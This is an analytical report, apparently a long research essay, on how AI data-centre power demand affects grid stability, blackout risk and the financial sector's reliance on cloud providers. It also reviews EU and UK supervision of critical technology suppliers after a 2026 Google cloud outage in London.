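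The quickest remedy is software that keeps the chips busy. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU and, when activity drops, gives it matrix multiplications to run as filler. It could raise a GPU's power to the maximum, and it slowed the training job by less than 5%. A 90-day training run would therefore take up to five days longer. Firefly also uses many CPU cores because it has to check every GPU each millisecond, and a fault in the filler program can crash the training job. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program, which the company tested on real training jobs.

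NVIDIA built a second remedy into its GB200 chips. The operator sets a minimum power level, limits on how fast power can rise or fall, and a delay before the chip powers down after its work stops. A test on real chips with a 65% minimum worked as intended, but it used an artificial square-wave program. Choukse and colleagues only simulated the effect on a real training trace, with a 90% minimum, and energy use rose by 10.5%. If that percentage applied to a whole site averaging 100 megawatts, the site would use about 92 gigawatt-hours more a year.

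Even at its highest setting, the power floor is only 90% of a chip's rated power, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so a 100-megawatt job could still vary by 20 megawatts. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) lists limits that grid operators have proposed for repeated swings, including 25 megawatts at American Transmission Company and 10 megawatts within five seconds in Texas, which this job would exceed.

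The chip feature also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, while Oracle estimates one to two years and says the feature is not a practical long-term solution. Both sources have a commercial interest, since NVIDIA staff co-wrote the first paper and Oracle was promoting its own software.

Batteries or capacitors in each rack could charge while the chips wait and discharge while they calculate. This wastes little energy and can lower the site's peak demand, but it requires new hardware, and Choukse and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

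Smoothing the regular cycle takes little storage. Batteries can flatten a 50-megawatt square wave at 0.4 hertz by supplying 25 megawatts for 1.25 seconds and then recharging, which requires about 9 kilowatt-hours of storage. A crash requires far more. Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar (2025) report in *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* that the utility Southern Company limits large customers to changes of 20 megawatts a minute in normal operation. If that limit applied to a crash that cut a site's demand by 100 megawatts, the batteries would have to absorb about 4,200 kilowatt-hours over five minutes, or 480 times as much.

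Choukse and colleagues therefore propose using storage for the regular cycle and the chips' own controls for starts and stops.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filler software | Tests on real GPUs; Oracle also used real training jobs | Under 5% slower training with Firefly, wasted energy, CPU cores |
| Power floor in the chip | Real chips with an artificial load; simulation for a real trace | 10.5% more energy at a 90% floor, limited service life |
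| Storage in the rack | Simulation | Batteries or capacitors, and space for them |

A larger battery beside the data centre could also help. Azizi, Babaei and colleagues (2026) simulated one with a control that counteracts oscillations and found that it suppressed them significantly.

### How large a swing a simulated grid can take

Krajacic and colleagues looked for the point at which the swings alone make a grid fail. Their smallest model has four connection points and a load of 1,500 megawatts, including a 150-megawatt data centre. They made the data centre's power demand jump up and down at the grid's natural frequency and increased the size of the jumps in steps.

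In the weakest version of the grid, where voltage is most sensitive to changes in load, the oscillation stayed bounded when the data centre's load swung 70 megawatts above and below its average. At 80 megawatts, the voltage collapsed. Two stronger versions withstood 80-megawatt swings. The weak grid would have passed an ordinary stability check, since its natural oscillation was well damped, with a damping ratio of 24.5%. Such checks test the response to small disturbances, but the large swings pushed this grid to a point where its equations no longer had a solution.

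The limit was very sensitive to the assumptions. When the researchers cut the generator's damping to a tenth, the weak grid became unstable once the load swung 41 megawatts above and below its average. Moving the swings 10% away from the critical frequency raised the limit again, to about 75 megawatts below that frequency and 136 above it.

Location mattered just as much. In a larger model with 14 generators, the limits at three neighbouring sites were 62, 161 and 217 megawatts above and below the average, each nearly a third of the power delivered at that site. Two data centres in the same area caused roughly twice the oscillation of one when their power use rose and fell together. When their swings were exactly opposite, only about 3% of one data centre's effect remained.

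AI companies could in principle schedule their jobs so that the swings in power demand cancel out, but the jobs would have to keep the same rhythm. If one job's demand swung at 0.40 hertz and another's at 0.41, the swings would go from cancelling to reinforcing each other in 50 seconds.

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports a much larger effect: with the highest share of data centres, the simulated grid's frequency swung by about 0.5 hertz from peak to trough, over five times the rise in Virginia in July 2026. However, the analysis finds that the simulated grid had unstable natural oscillations, which amplified weak swings. A more stable grid would have responded less.

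These thresholds are better for comparing cases than for setting a limit in megawatts. Krajacic and colleagues found that their formulas and simulations differed by only about 2 to 3%, but both start from the same description of the grid. Their smallest model also keeps the turbine's power constant, and the simulated swings repeat perfectly, but the training load that Dominion measured was not perfectly periodic. The simulations are good evidence that weak connections, poor damping and matching frequencies are dangerous together. Whether a real weak grid fails at 40, 80 or 200 megawatts depends on details that its operator would have to measure.

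### Simulating a larger simultaneous loss

Ride-through means staying connected during a brief disturbance. Simulations of it have to estimate both how much demand would disappear after a fault and how much the grid can safely lose. ERCOT's simulations for Texas used 2,600 megawatts as the safe limit.

The eastern grid is much larger, and the Virginia events give a rough idea of how much load it could suddenly lose and still withstand. Losses of about 1,500 megawatts of load in 2024 and 3,800 in 2026 raised the frequency by 0.047 and 0.092 hertz. Zahedi and colleagues write that most generator codes require continuous operation up to about 60.6 hertz. If the frequency started at exactly 60 hertz and rose in proportion to the loss, reaching that level would take a sudden loss of 19,000 to 25,000 megawatts, at least five times the 2026 loss.

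This estimate leaves out voltage, which would probably become dangerous much earlier near the data centres. Spain's blackout showed that a much smaller loss can be enough to cause a blackout where the voltage is already high, so a single threshold in megawatts for the whole eastern grid would be misleading.

Estimating how much demand would disappear is harder. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reviews 160 documents and finds no case in which engineers finalised a model of a particular data centre and then used it to successfully predict the centre's response to a later, measured disturbance. Companies may have run such tests privately.

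The review found two published comparisons between a standard model and real events. In the first, a data centre of about 200 megawatts in the western US stayed connected while its voltage fell to half of normal and its current doubled. The standard model did not reproduce this. In the second, the model's current differed from the measured current by 112% in a deep dip and 22% in a shallow one. Adjusting the model separately for each dip cut these errors to 9% and 6.6%, which shows that it can be fitted to an event that has already been measured, but not that it can predict a new one.

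Planning models and assumptions can underestimate or overestimate how much load a fault will disconnect. NERC has told planners to use at least a model called PERC1, which represents when equipment stops drawing power and when it reconnects. PERC1 cannot count voltage dips, so it could underestimate a loss. By itself, it could not reproduce the main part of the 2024 event, when most of the load disconnected on the third dip. Planning guidance suggests assuming that a site with unknown settings transfers to backup if its voltage falls below 70% for 20 milliseconds. This assumption would have wrongly counted 200 megawatts as lost at the western data centre, which stayed connected through a deeper dip from a 400-millisecond fault.

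The same site can respond differently to similar voltage dips. In May 2025, a site on Dominion's network dropped about a fifth of its load when the voltage fell to 72% of normal for 67 milliseconds. The next month, it dropped its entire load when the voltage fell to 75% for 75 milliseconds. The second dip was slightly longer, and the owner may also have changed the site's settings between the two events.

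Grid operators are using such models anyway. Ireland's EirGrid combines its own simulations with models that data centres supply to set a limit on the total data centre demand the grid can accept. Its proposed rules would let data centre owners support their assessments with their own equipment tests, but would include no electrical testing at grid level.

The estimate of how much load a grid can safely lose is more trustworthy than the estimate of how much it would lose. A standard that FERC approved in February 2026 requires generator owners to compare their models with measured behaviour, but none of the operators' procedures in the review requires a comparable test for data centres with a pass mark set in advance.

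### Real disturbances and their sources

Engineers have traced several real oscillations to data centres or similar sites, but most were unrelated to AI training. One in Virginia, at more than 14 hertz, lasted over two hours. Mishra and colleagues attribute it to an unstable UPS in a data centre that was not training AI.

In October 2024 a cryptocurrency mine in Texas produced 23-hertz oscillations of about 50 megawatts. *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) reports that they appeared when the site's demand reached about 320 megawatts and subsided as demand fell.

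In the Texas case, the grid's own sensors also misrepresented the oscillation. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that the sensors sent 30 readings a second, too few to follow anything faster than 15 hertz. The sensors showed an oscillation of about 7.5 hertz and 25 megawatts, a third of the real frequency and half the real size. They work well for the slow swings between regions, but they could fail to show the faster ones that threaten turbine shafts.

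*Dynamic Modeling of Data Center Computing Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) lists a third event linked to data centres, a 1-hertz forced oscillation in the Midwest. That frequency would fit a training cycle but is not enough to identify the source, because faulty controls at a power station can also produce slow oscillations.

Choukse and colleagues write that several utilities have documented effects from synchronised computing. However, they cite a 2019 NERC document, written before training jobs reached their present size, and the only event they describe from it is the Florida oscillation, which was caused by a power station.

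The clearest case of a disturbance traced to AI training is therefore Dominion's in July 2025. It reportedly set off overload alarms and led to an investigation, but did not affect the nearest generators. This supports the claim that AI can mildly disturb the grid, but it is not evidence that training has caused an outage.

The site in that case was rated at only 100 megawatts. If Colossus 2, the largest campus in Epoch AI's records, swung by the same share of its 1,246 megawatts of IT power, its swings would be 125 to 187 megawatts, close to the 200 megawatts that drove the Florida oscillation. How much of that reached the grid would depend on whether its owner used filler software, power floors or batteries.

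## Forecasts of power shortage and estimates of loss

Power swings and sudden disconnections last seconds or minutes. AI could also harm critical services more slowly, if data centres add demand faster than utilities add power stations. On the hottest afternoon or coldest morning, demand would then exceed supply, and grid operators would have to cut off some customers.

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) forecasts that summer peak demand across the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico will rise by about 224 gigawatts in ten years. That would put the summer peak 24% above its 2025 level, according to Utility Dive. Winter peak demand is forecast to rise by 245 gigawatts. The forecast for ten-year growth in summer peak demand was 55 gigawatts in the 2022 edition, 80 in 2023 and 132 in 2024, according to a NERC infographic. NERC expects 13 of the 23 areas it studied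 to have trouble securing enough supply at some point in the decade.

### How NERC arrives at 224 gigawatts

NERC adds up forecasts made by utilities. A data centre developer asks the local utility for a connection and says how much power the site will need. The utility decides which projects are firm enough to count, then adds them to the demand it expects from homes, factories and electric cars in average weather. NERC collected these forecasts in July 2025 and assumes that demand is equally likely to turn out higher or lower than each one.

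Data centres account for most of the growth. In the United States, they make up about 90 of the 166 gigawatts that utilities expect to add in five years, or 55%, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025). Few utilities distinguish between types of data centre, so AI's share of the 90 gigawatts is unknown.

NERC then compares demand with supply. It counts existing power stations, subtracts those with confirmed retirement dates, and adds new ones whose owners have signed a connection agreement. A simulation of every hour of 2027 and 2029 estimates how often each area would run short. The traditional planning standard allows a shortage on one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year.

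A few gigawatts can change the answer enormously. Take an invented grid with 75 days a year of very hot or very cold weather. On those days it has 15 gigawatts to spare on average, but breakdowns and the weather move that figure up and down with a standard deviation of 5 gigawatts. If the variation follows a bell curve, new data centres have this effect:

| Extra data centre demand at the worst hour | Average spare supply | Days of shortage per year |
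|---|---|---|
| None | 15 GW | 0.1 |
| 2.5 GW | 12.5 GW | 0.5 |
| 5 GW | 10 GW | 1.7 |
| 7.5 GW | 7.5 GW | 5 |
| 10 GW | 5 GW | 12 |

Ten gigawatts use up two-thirds of the spare supply and multiply the shortage days by more than 100. Real studies produce jumps of this size. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator projects outages on PJM's grid on more than 13 days a year in the worst case. But because shortage days rise so steeply, a forecast only a few gigawatts too high can make a safe grid look unsafe.

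### Ghost demand

Large customers, mostly data centres, have asked utilities in parts of the Midwest, the Mid-Atlantic and the South for more than 700 gigawatts of power, according to Reuters' *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026). That is over ten times what all American data centres are thought to use now. Requests in Texas alone rose from about 48 gigawatts in 2023 to more than 474, and the state froze new data centre connections while it investigated which plans were real.

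Much of this demand will never exist. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt site can apply to five utilities and build wherever the connection comes first. Each utility sees only its own application, and if all five count it in full, the national total includes 2,500 megawatts for a single site. A utility could count only a fifth of each request, but it would need to know how many such projects usually get built. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) notes that there is little history to learn from.

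NERC's figure of 224 gigawatts leaves out most speculative projects, because utilities are supposed to count only those with real commitments. Texas goes further and cuts the requested power of new data centres by almost half, since existing sites have used far less than they asked for. The remaining total is probably still too high. Grid Strategies puts the excess at roughly 25 of the 90 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive. In January 2026, PJM lowered its forecast for summer 2027 from about 164 gigawatts to 160, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. Reuters found that major utilities reduced their data centre figures once they required upfront payments.

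At least one forecast has been revised upward. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, projects that data centres will use 9 to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% today. That range is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios for 2030.

The most detailed critique of NERC was written by Grid Strategies for four environmental groups. In *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) object that NERC counts data centres that planners are still studying, but counts power stations only once their owners have signed a connection agreement. When they added the generators likely to be finished by 2030, allowing for past cancellation rates, most of the shortfalls disappeared. They also object that NERC ignores imports without a firm contract, although the Midwestern grid operator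 MISO imported more than 13 gigawatts during Winter Storm Uri in 2021.

This is a good objection, but it depends on the generators arriving on time, and as many as 85% of the projects that join a connection queue never connect. NERC's risk analysis may also be too optimistic, because it leaves out the announced closures of 65 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants whose owners haven't begun the formal process. Brooks and colleagues' argument that chip supply will limit data centre growth to 65 gigawatts is weaker, because the estimate dates from May 2024 and chipmakers have expanded since. NERC replied that it had followed its published criteria, according to Utility Dive.

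A lack of power stations can also leave new customers waiting to connect instead of causing a blackout. Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, reports an estimate by Ascend Analytics that over 80% of the large new customers seeking connections in Texas will have no matching generation by 2030. These customers can't cause a shortage while the grid operator makes them wait. The danger comes from customers who are connected because new power stations are expected, when those stations are then finished late.

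Plant outages are putting pressure on supply as well as AI. Coal plants lost 39.8 terawatt-hours more potential output to breakdowns and other problems in 2025 than in 2024, and gas plants lost 19.1 more, according to *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026). The combined increase equals about 6.7 gigawatts missing around the clock, though some of it would have fallen in hours when nobody needed the power.

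### A storm without planned blackouts, and a warm evening with one

In late January 2026, snow, freezing rain and low temperatures during Winter Storm Fern cut power to more than a million homes and businesses, according to E&E News' *DOE gives big power players storm-related break on air pollution*. But operators avoided planned blackouts. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) reports that a review by FERC and NERC credited better preparation and power transfers between regions. Even so, the system ran "very close to the edge", according to *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026).

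On 24 January the federal government also authorised ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026). Two days later the Department of Energy (2026) gave PJM and the utility Duke Energy the same permission. PJM faced a possible record run of days with demand above 130 gigawatts, and could switch volunteering data centres to their own generators, according to Energy Central's *DOE expands use of emergency orders amid winter freeze*.

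Energy Secretary Chris Wright complained in December that 35 gigawatts of backup generators were sitting idle, according to E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*. The clearest case of their use came on 2 February, when Florida drew on about 300 megawatts of backup generation, under 1% of Wright's total. Hundreds of Publix grocery stores took part, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms*. The department has an obvious interest in claiming that it prevented blackouts and saved lives.

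Some of the million customers without power were surely clinics, pumping stations or mobile phone masts, since ice also damages the lines that serve them. More power stations wouldn't have helped. NERC attributes 80% of all interruptions to local low-voltage networks, which its assessment doesn't cover.

A real shortage had occurred eight months earlier in Louisiana, on 25 May 2025. One nuclear plant was down for planned work, another had stopped unexpectedly, and part of the transmission network was out of service. MISO ordered local utilities to cut about 600 megawatts, and roughly 100,000 customers in and around New Orleans lost power for several hours that evening. AI demand was not reported as a cause.

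### Whom operators disconnect

Operators disconnect customers as a last resort. They first import power, call up reserves, ask the public to use less and cut power to customers who have agreed to this for payment. If supply still falls short, the operator divides the shortfall among its utilities, usually in proportion to their demand. Each utility then switches off some of its feeders, the local lines that each serve a few hundred or a few thousand customers, and rotates the cuts so that nobody is without power for long.

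Utilities try to exempt feeders that serve hospitals, emergency services and water plants from controlled power cuts. They also exempt some feeders that they reserve for an automatic system, which disconnects customers within seconds if the grid's frequency collapses. Houses on the same feeder as a hospital therefore often keep their power, and the remaining feeders take a larger share of the cuts.

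Rotating outages worked badly in Texas in February 2021, when ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days, because utilities had too few unprotected feeders left to rotate. The federal inquiry found that most of the gas production and processing sites it surveyed were missing from the lists of critical customers. Cutting their power reduced the supply of gas to power stations that were already short of it. Utilities can therefore lengthen a shortage by cutting off a supplier they did not know was critical.

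This system works poorly for large data centres because many connect directly to the transmission network, and switching off neighbourhood feeders doesn't cut their power. Homes could lose power while a nearby AI campus keeps training. Texas has since given ERCOT the authority to curtail new large customers. Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* reports, citing NERC's latest winter outlook, that operators elsewhere can seek emergency authority from the Department of Energy to switch large customers to their backup generators.

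Such an order applies to a whole site, so if the building holds a bank's servers as well as AI chips, both could end up on diesel. The site's owner can do better by pausing the AI work and keeping the bank's servers on grid power, if the two have separate electrical supplies or the software can tell them apart.

### AI work that can wait

The best argument that AI could make the grid safer is that training jobs can pause, which hospitals and steel furnaces can't easily do. In the invented grid above, 10 gigawatts of data centres that always switched off in time would leave the risk at 0.1 days a year.

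In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University used hourly demand data to estimate how much constant new load each of 22 American grid areas, covering 95% of the country's peak, could serve without exceeding its past seasonal peaks. The total was 76 gigawatts if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use. That equals about 22 hours at full power, but most of the cuts would be partial and last a couple of hours each. The study left out limits on transmission lines, so a particular city might be able to serve much less new load.

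Tests on real chips have been small. In Phoenix in May 2025, the software company Emerald AI cut the power of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours during high demand, without slowing its jobs beyond agreed limits. The cluster drew a few hundred kilowatts, thousands of times less than Colossus 2. A 25% cut also does much less than a shutdown. In the invented grid, it would reduce new demand from 10 gigawatts to 7.5 and shortage days from 12 to 5, which is still 50 times the standard.

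The reliability of these cuts in demand matters as much as their size. If a quarter of the 10 gigawatts failed to switch off, the grid would have a shortage nearly five times as often as the standard allows. Planners are nevertheless starting to rely on such cuts. ERCOT's forecast assumes that its new emergency powers would reduce the growth in peak demand by 84%, according to Brooks and colleagues.

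Data centre owners have reasons to resist flexible power use, since idle chips lose money, live requests can't wait, and even Microsoft's Atlanta training site has a strict target for downtime. Flexibility also doesn't automatically give a grid more spare capacity. If a utility uses it to connect more data centres without adding power stations, the risk to everyone else stays the same, or rises when a site doesn't cut its power use as asked.

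### What a long failure would cost

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has published separate scenarios for a long blackout and a long cloud outage. *Business Blackout* (2015), written with the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. The attack leaves 93 million people without power, some for a day and others for weeks, and costs the economy $243 billion. The most extreme version costs more than $1 trillion.

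The 2003 blackout in the same part of the country gives a rough check on the Lloyd's estimate. It hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of whom had power again within two days, and official estimates put the American cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. That is at most about $200 a person, compared with $2,600 in the Lloyd's scenario. Inflation explains little of the gap, which exists mainly because the scenario assumes damaged machines and weeks of waiting for power.

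*Cloud Down* (2018), by Lloyd's and the risk modeller AIR Worldwide, estimates that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost American businesses about $15 billion, of which insurers would pay less than $3 billion. Companies rely on the cloud much more now, so the figure is probably too low. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which did not take down any cloud provider, directly cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Health care companies lost the most, about $1.9 billion.

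Neither of the Lloyd's scenarios combines a grid failure with a separate cloud failure, and adding the two figures wouldn't give the cost of both. The sum would count some losses twice, because a shop without electricity loses the same sales whether or not its payment software works. But a cloud failure would also stop businesses that still had power, and it could slow grid repairs. If it turned a two-day blackout into a two-week one, the combined loss could be far above the sum.

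*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, models a day on which one of the five most active American banks can receive payments but not send them. On average, 38% of the rest of the payment network is badly affected because other banks are left short of cash. If banks react by hoarding cash, the payments not made total more than 2.5 times the country's daily economic output. This figure measures disruption, not cost, because most of the payments would be late rather than lost. The study assumes a working grid and an initial failure at only one bank. A cloud provider's failure could stop several banks at once, and the study identifies shared suppliers as an additional risk.

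Industry exercises test how people respond to a failure but don't estimate losses. In November 2023 SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade body, ran Quantum Dawn VII, in which financial firms rehearsed the loss of a critical outside supplier. In NERC's GridEx, held every two years, utilities practise responding to cyber and physical attacks on the grid. Communications companies have also taken part, so GridEx comes closer than Quantum Dawn to rehearsing a joint failure. An exercise can reveal that nobody knows who decides when to close a market or which substation to restore first, but it can't show whether the generators would start.

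### What a catastrophe would require

Suppose a catastrophe means weeks without payments, medical records or government services across a large region. A shortage of power would have to lead to several further failures, and each has a different amount of evidence behind it:

| Step | Closest real case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power stays off for many days | Texas in 2021, when some customers waited for days | A case in which a supply shortage lasted for weeks |
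| Backup power fails at many data centres | London in October 2026, one building | A case of generators across a region running out of fuel |
| Services can't move to another region | London, where some customers couldn't get machines in other zones | A test with a whole region down and its customers all moving at once |
| Repairs stall or data is lost | Daejeon's fire, which destroyed files with no outside copy | Evidence that restoring a large grid depends on public cloud services |

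The first step, weeks without power, is the hardest for AI demand alone to cause. A shortage ends when the weather eases or a power station returns to service, and planned blackouts are meant to protect equipment from damage. An outage that long normally requires something worse, such as a hurricane, a war or the destroyed generators in the Lloyd's scenario. AI demand could still matter after such an event, because a grid with little spare capacity has fewer ways to work around what it has lost. AI did not cause the power shortages in Texas in 2021 or New Orleans in 2025, so the evidence for this effect comes from forecasts.

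## Laws on critical technology suppliers and their first tests

Cloud companies control much of what keeps a local fault from becoming a long outage, including the generators, the spare machines in other zones and the software that moves work between zones. Until recently, European financial regulators could supervise only the banks that rented these services, and a bank cannot inspect the program that starts its supplier's generators.

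The European Union and Britain now let financial regulators directly supervise a technology supplier if enough financial firms depend on it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025, and Britain's critical third parties regime came into force two weeks earlier.

### How the EU chooses its critical suppliers

DORA covers banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms. Each must keep a register of its contracts with suppliers of information and communications technology (ICT) and mark the ones that support critical functions. Three EU authorities, which deal with banking, securities markets, and insurance and pensions, combine the registers and decide together which suppliers are critical. They have to consider:

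- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number and size of its customers
- how important those customers are to the financial system
- how much the customers rely on the supplier for critical functions
- how hard it would be to switch to another supplier.

The authorities collected the registers in spring 2025 and gave the likely candidates six weeks to object. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 suppliers:

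| Main business | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
| Data centre buildings | Equinix, InterXion (part of Digital Realty) |

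The list includes Equinix and InterXion, which lease space in shared buildings where a bank's servers may stand near an AI company's. It includes no company whose main business is AI models, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop them.

One of the three authorities leads the supervision of each supplier. It examines whether the supplier's services are secure, available and able to grow with demand, how well its data centres are physically protected, how it handles incidents and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. It can demand documents and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could be fined up to €1 million a day and roughly €180 million in total.

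Under DORA, a supplier can be fined for refusing to cooperate. A supplier that cooperates but runs a fragile system receives recommendations instead, and has 60 days to say whether it will follow them or explain why not. The authority can publicise a poor explanation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service. They would find this hard to do if half the banks in a country depended on the supplier, because the order would itself cause the disruption that DORA exists to prevent.

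### Britain's six rules

In Britain the Treasury designates suppliers, usually on the recommendation of the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. The Treasury can do so only if a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It must also consider how many firms, and what kinds, use the supplier and how much the services matter to them.

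The Treasury announced its first four designations on 10 July 2026, and they took effect on 13 July. They cover the arms of Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Microsoft's Irish operating company, and Oracle's British subsidiary (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Treasury told MPs that these were the largest cloud suppliers to British finance and that it designates particular legal entities. The EU authorities named the same entities for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. British and EU supervisors both oversee these three companies, and they have signed an agreement to share information.

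A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules:

1. Conduct its business with integrity.
2. Conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence.
3. Act prudently.
4. Have effective risk strategies and risk management systems.
5. Organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively.
6. Deal with the regulators openly and cooperatively, and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know.

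The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies very similar rules to banks. These rules are broad enough to cover faults that nobody foresaw. For example, London's two generator controllers ran the same program, and regulators could ask whether a supplier has used due skill and care if it buys a backup with the same flaw as the original.

More detailed requirements cover eight areas: governance, risk management, supply chains, technology and cyber resilience, system changes, mapping, incidents, and ending services. The mapping requirement is the most relevant to shared infrastructure. Within a year of designation, a supplier must document the people, premises, equipment and outside suppliers that support each of the services most important to finance, and how they connect. It must also set a tolerable level of disruption for each of those services, test itself against severe scenarios,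 and report serious incidents to regulators and affected firms.

The regulators can demand information, commission an expert's report and direct a supplier to act. If it breaks the rules they can censure it publicly, or limit or forbid its services to financial firms. They can't fine it. Britain's rules bind four suppliers, while the EU's recommendations go to 19 suppliers that can decline them:

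| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three EU financial authorities jointly | The Treasury |
| Suppliers so far | 19 | 4 |
| What they must do | Cooperate with examinations; accept recommendations or explain why not | Follow binding rules |
| Ordinary penalty | Fines for obstruction; publicity | Public censure |
| Last resort | Supervisors order banks to suspend the service | Regulators restrict or forbid the service |

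### What banks still answer for

Neither law moves any responsibility from the bank to its supplier. The Treasury told MPs that designation "does not diminish the responsibilities of regulated firms" and implies no judgement about the supplier's quality.

In Britain, a bank must identify its important services, such as card payments, set a limit on how long each can be disrupted, and be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances, including the failure of a supplier. DORA requires most financial firms to keep redundant computing capacity and to have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function.

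Regulators have fined a bank for a supplier's failure before. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new system run by a sister company, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. The FCA and PRA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the PRA fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure the bank managed the supplier properly.

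Neely points out that Revolut answers to its customers for infrastructure "it neither controls nor can easily supervise", because a cloud company will not accept unlimited liability in a contract. A bank can still buy protection, and some of Google's customers in London had bought protection that worked. But a bank can't buy protection against faults it has no way to check for, and only Google, or someone with the right to examine Google, could have found the scheduling error that left Apigee X customers in London unprotected.

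### Ninety-nine days after designation

Google's London zone lost power on 20 October 2026, after a cable fault and an error in the controls that should have started the generators. Google had been a designated supplier for 99 days. Its first self-assessment was due three months after designation, the week before the outage, and its map of the resources behind its services was not due until July 2027. The regulators had therefore barely started to examine Google when the outage happened.

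Reuters called the outage the first major test of the new rules. The European Banking Authority said it had contacted Google to find out what had happened and how EU firms might be affected, Reuters reported the next day in *Europe’s financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks* (Seers and Howcroft, 2026). The FCA said it was engaging with Google, which has to report serious outages to British regulators. The Bank of England declined to comment. Parliament's Treasury Committee wrote to both the Bank and the FCA to ask how they had responded, how large the disruption was and what financial harm it had caused.

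The committee was right to ask for figures, because it's hard to judge how serious the outage was without a count of failed payments. The regulators' answer, and any findings they have made about Google, do not appear to be public.

The authorities' publications since then have been more general. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November warns that common dependencies can intensify disruption, and that advances in AI are deepening the links between financial firms through shared technologies and providers. According to the Chinese newswire Cailian Press, the Bank also drew the lesson from the Google outage, and the Microsoft outage that followed in November, that financial firms must not rely too heavily on a single supplier. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published the same month, lists heavy reliance on a few suppliers among the factors that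 amplify operational risk.

A second supplier is expensive, though, and a British bank that uses Google may have no cheaper choice. Heaton (2026) points out in *Which suppliers could you not work without for a day?* that London is Google's only British region. A bank that has to keep its data in the country can spread its systems across London's zones, but it needs another supplier to run them outside that region.

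Several tests and rules are on the way:

- In October an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider, the same month that London lost a zone.
- In December the financial authorities were due to practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once.
- The Bank's 2027 resilience stress test will include a scenario about frontier AI.
- From 18 March 2027, firms will have to report operational incidents and their important suppliers in a common format.

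The last of these could matter most, because it would give British regulators something closer to the EU's registers and so a better basis for choosing which suppliers to designate next. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) also describes a joint consultation on cyber risk. The consultation is open until 26 February 2027 and explains how existing requirements apply, without adding new ones.

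### AI jobs, spare machines and the shared grid

The London outage involved no known fault in how AI work was handled. The broader worry is that AI computing runs alongside banks' systems, takes up machines the banks would need in an emergency, or strains the power grid that both rely on. Supervisors have some authority over each of these problems, but not enough to deal fully with any of them.

British oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms. If a bank uses a cloud company's AI model for something important, regulators can examine that service. An AI company's training job in the same building falls outside their remit because it is not a service to a bank, even if it shares a chiller with the bank's servers. The supplier's map of its resources should include the chiller, but nothing published suggests that the map has to show who else depends on the chiller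 or how much of its capacity AI racks use.

The regulators' public work on AI concerns a different danger, AI-assisted hacking. Business Quarter reports that 88% of firms responding to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected the hacking abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The information-sharing forum that the Bank launched in July and the December exercise both address this threat. That focus is reasonable given the year's incidents, but a stress test built around AI-assisted attacks won't measure how many spare servers a region has.

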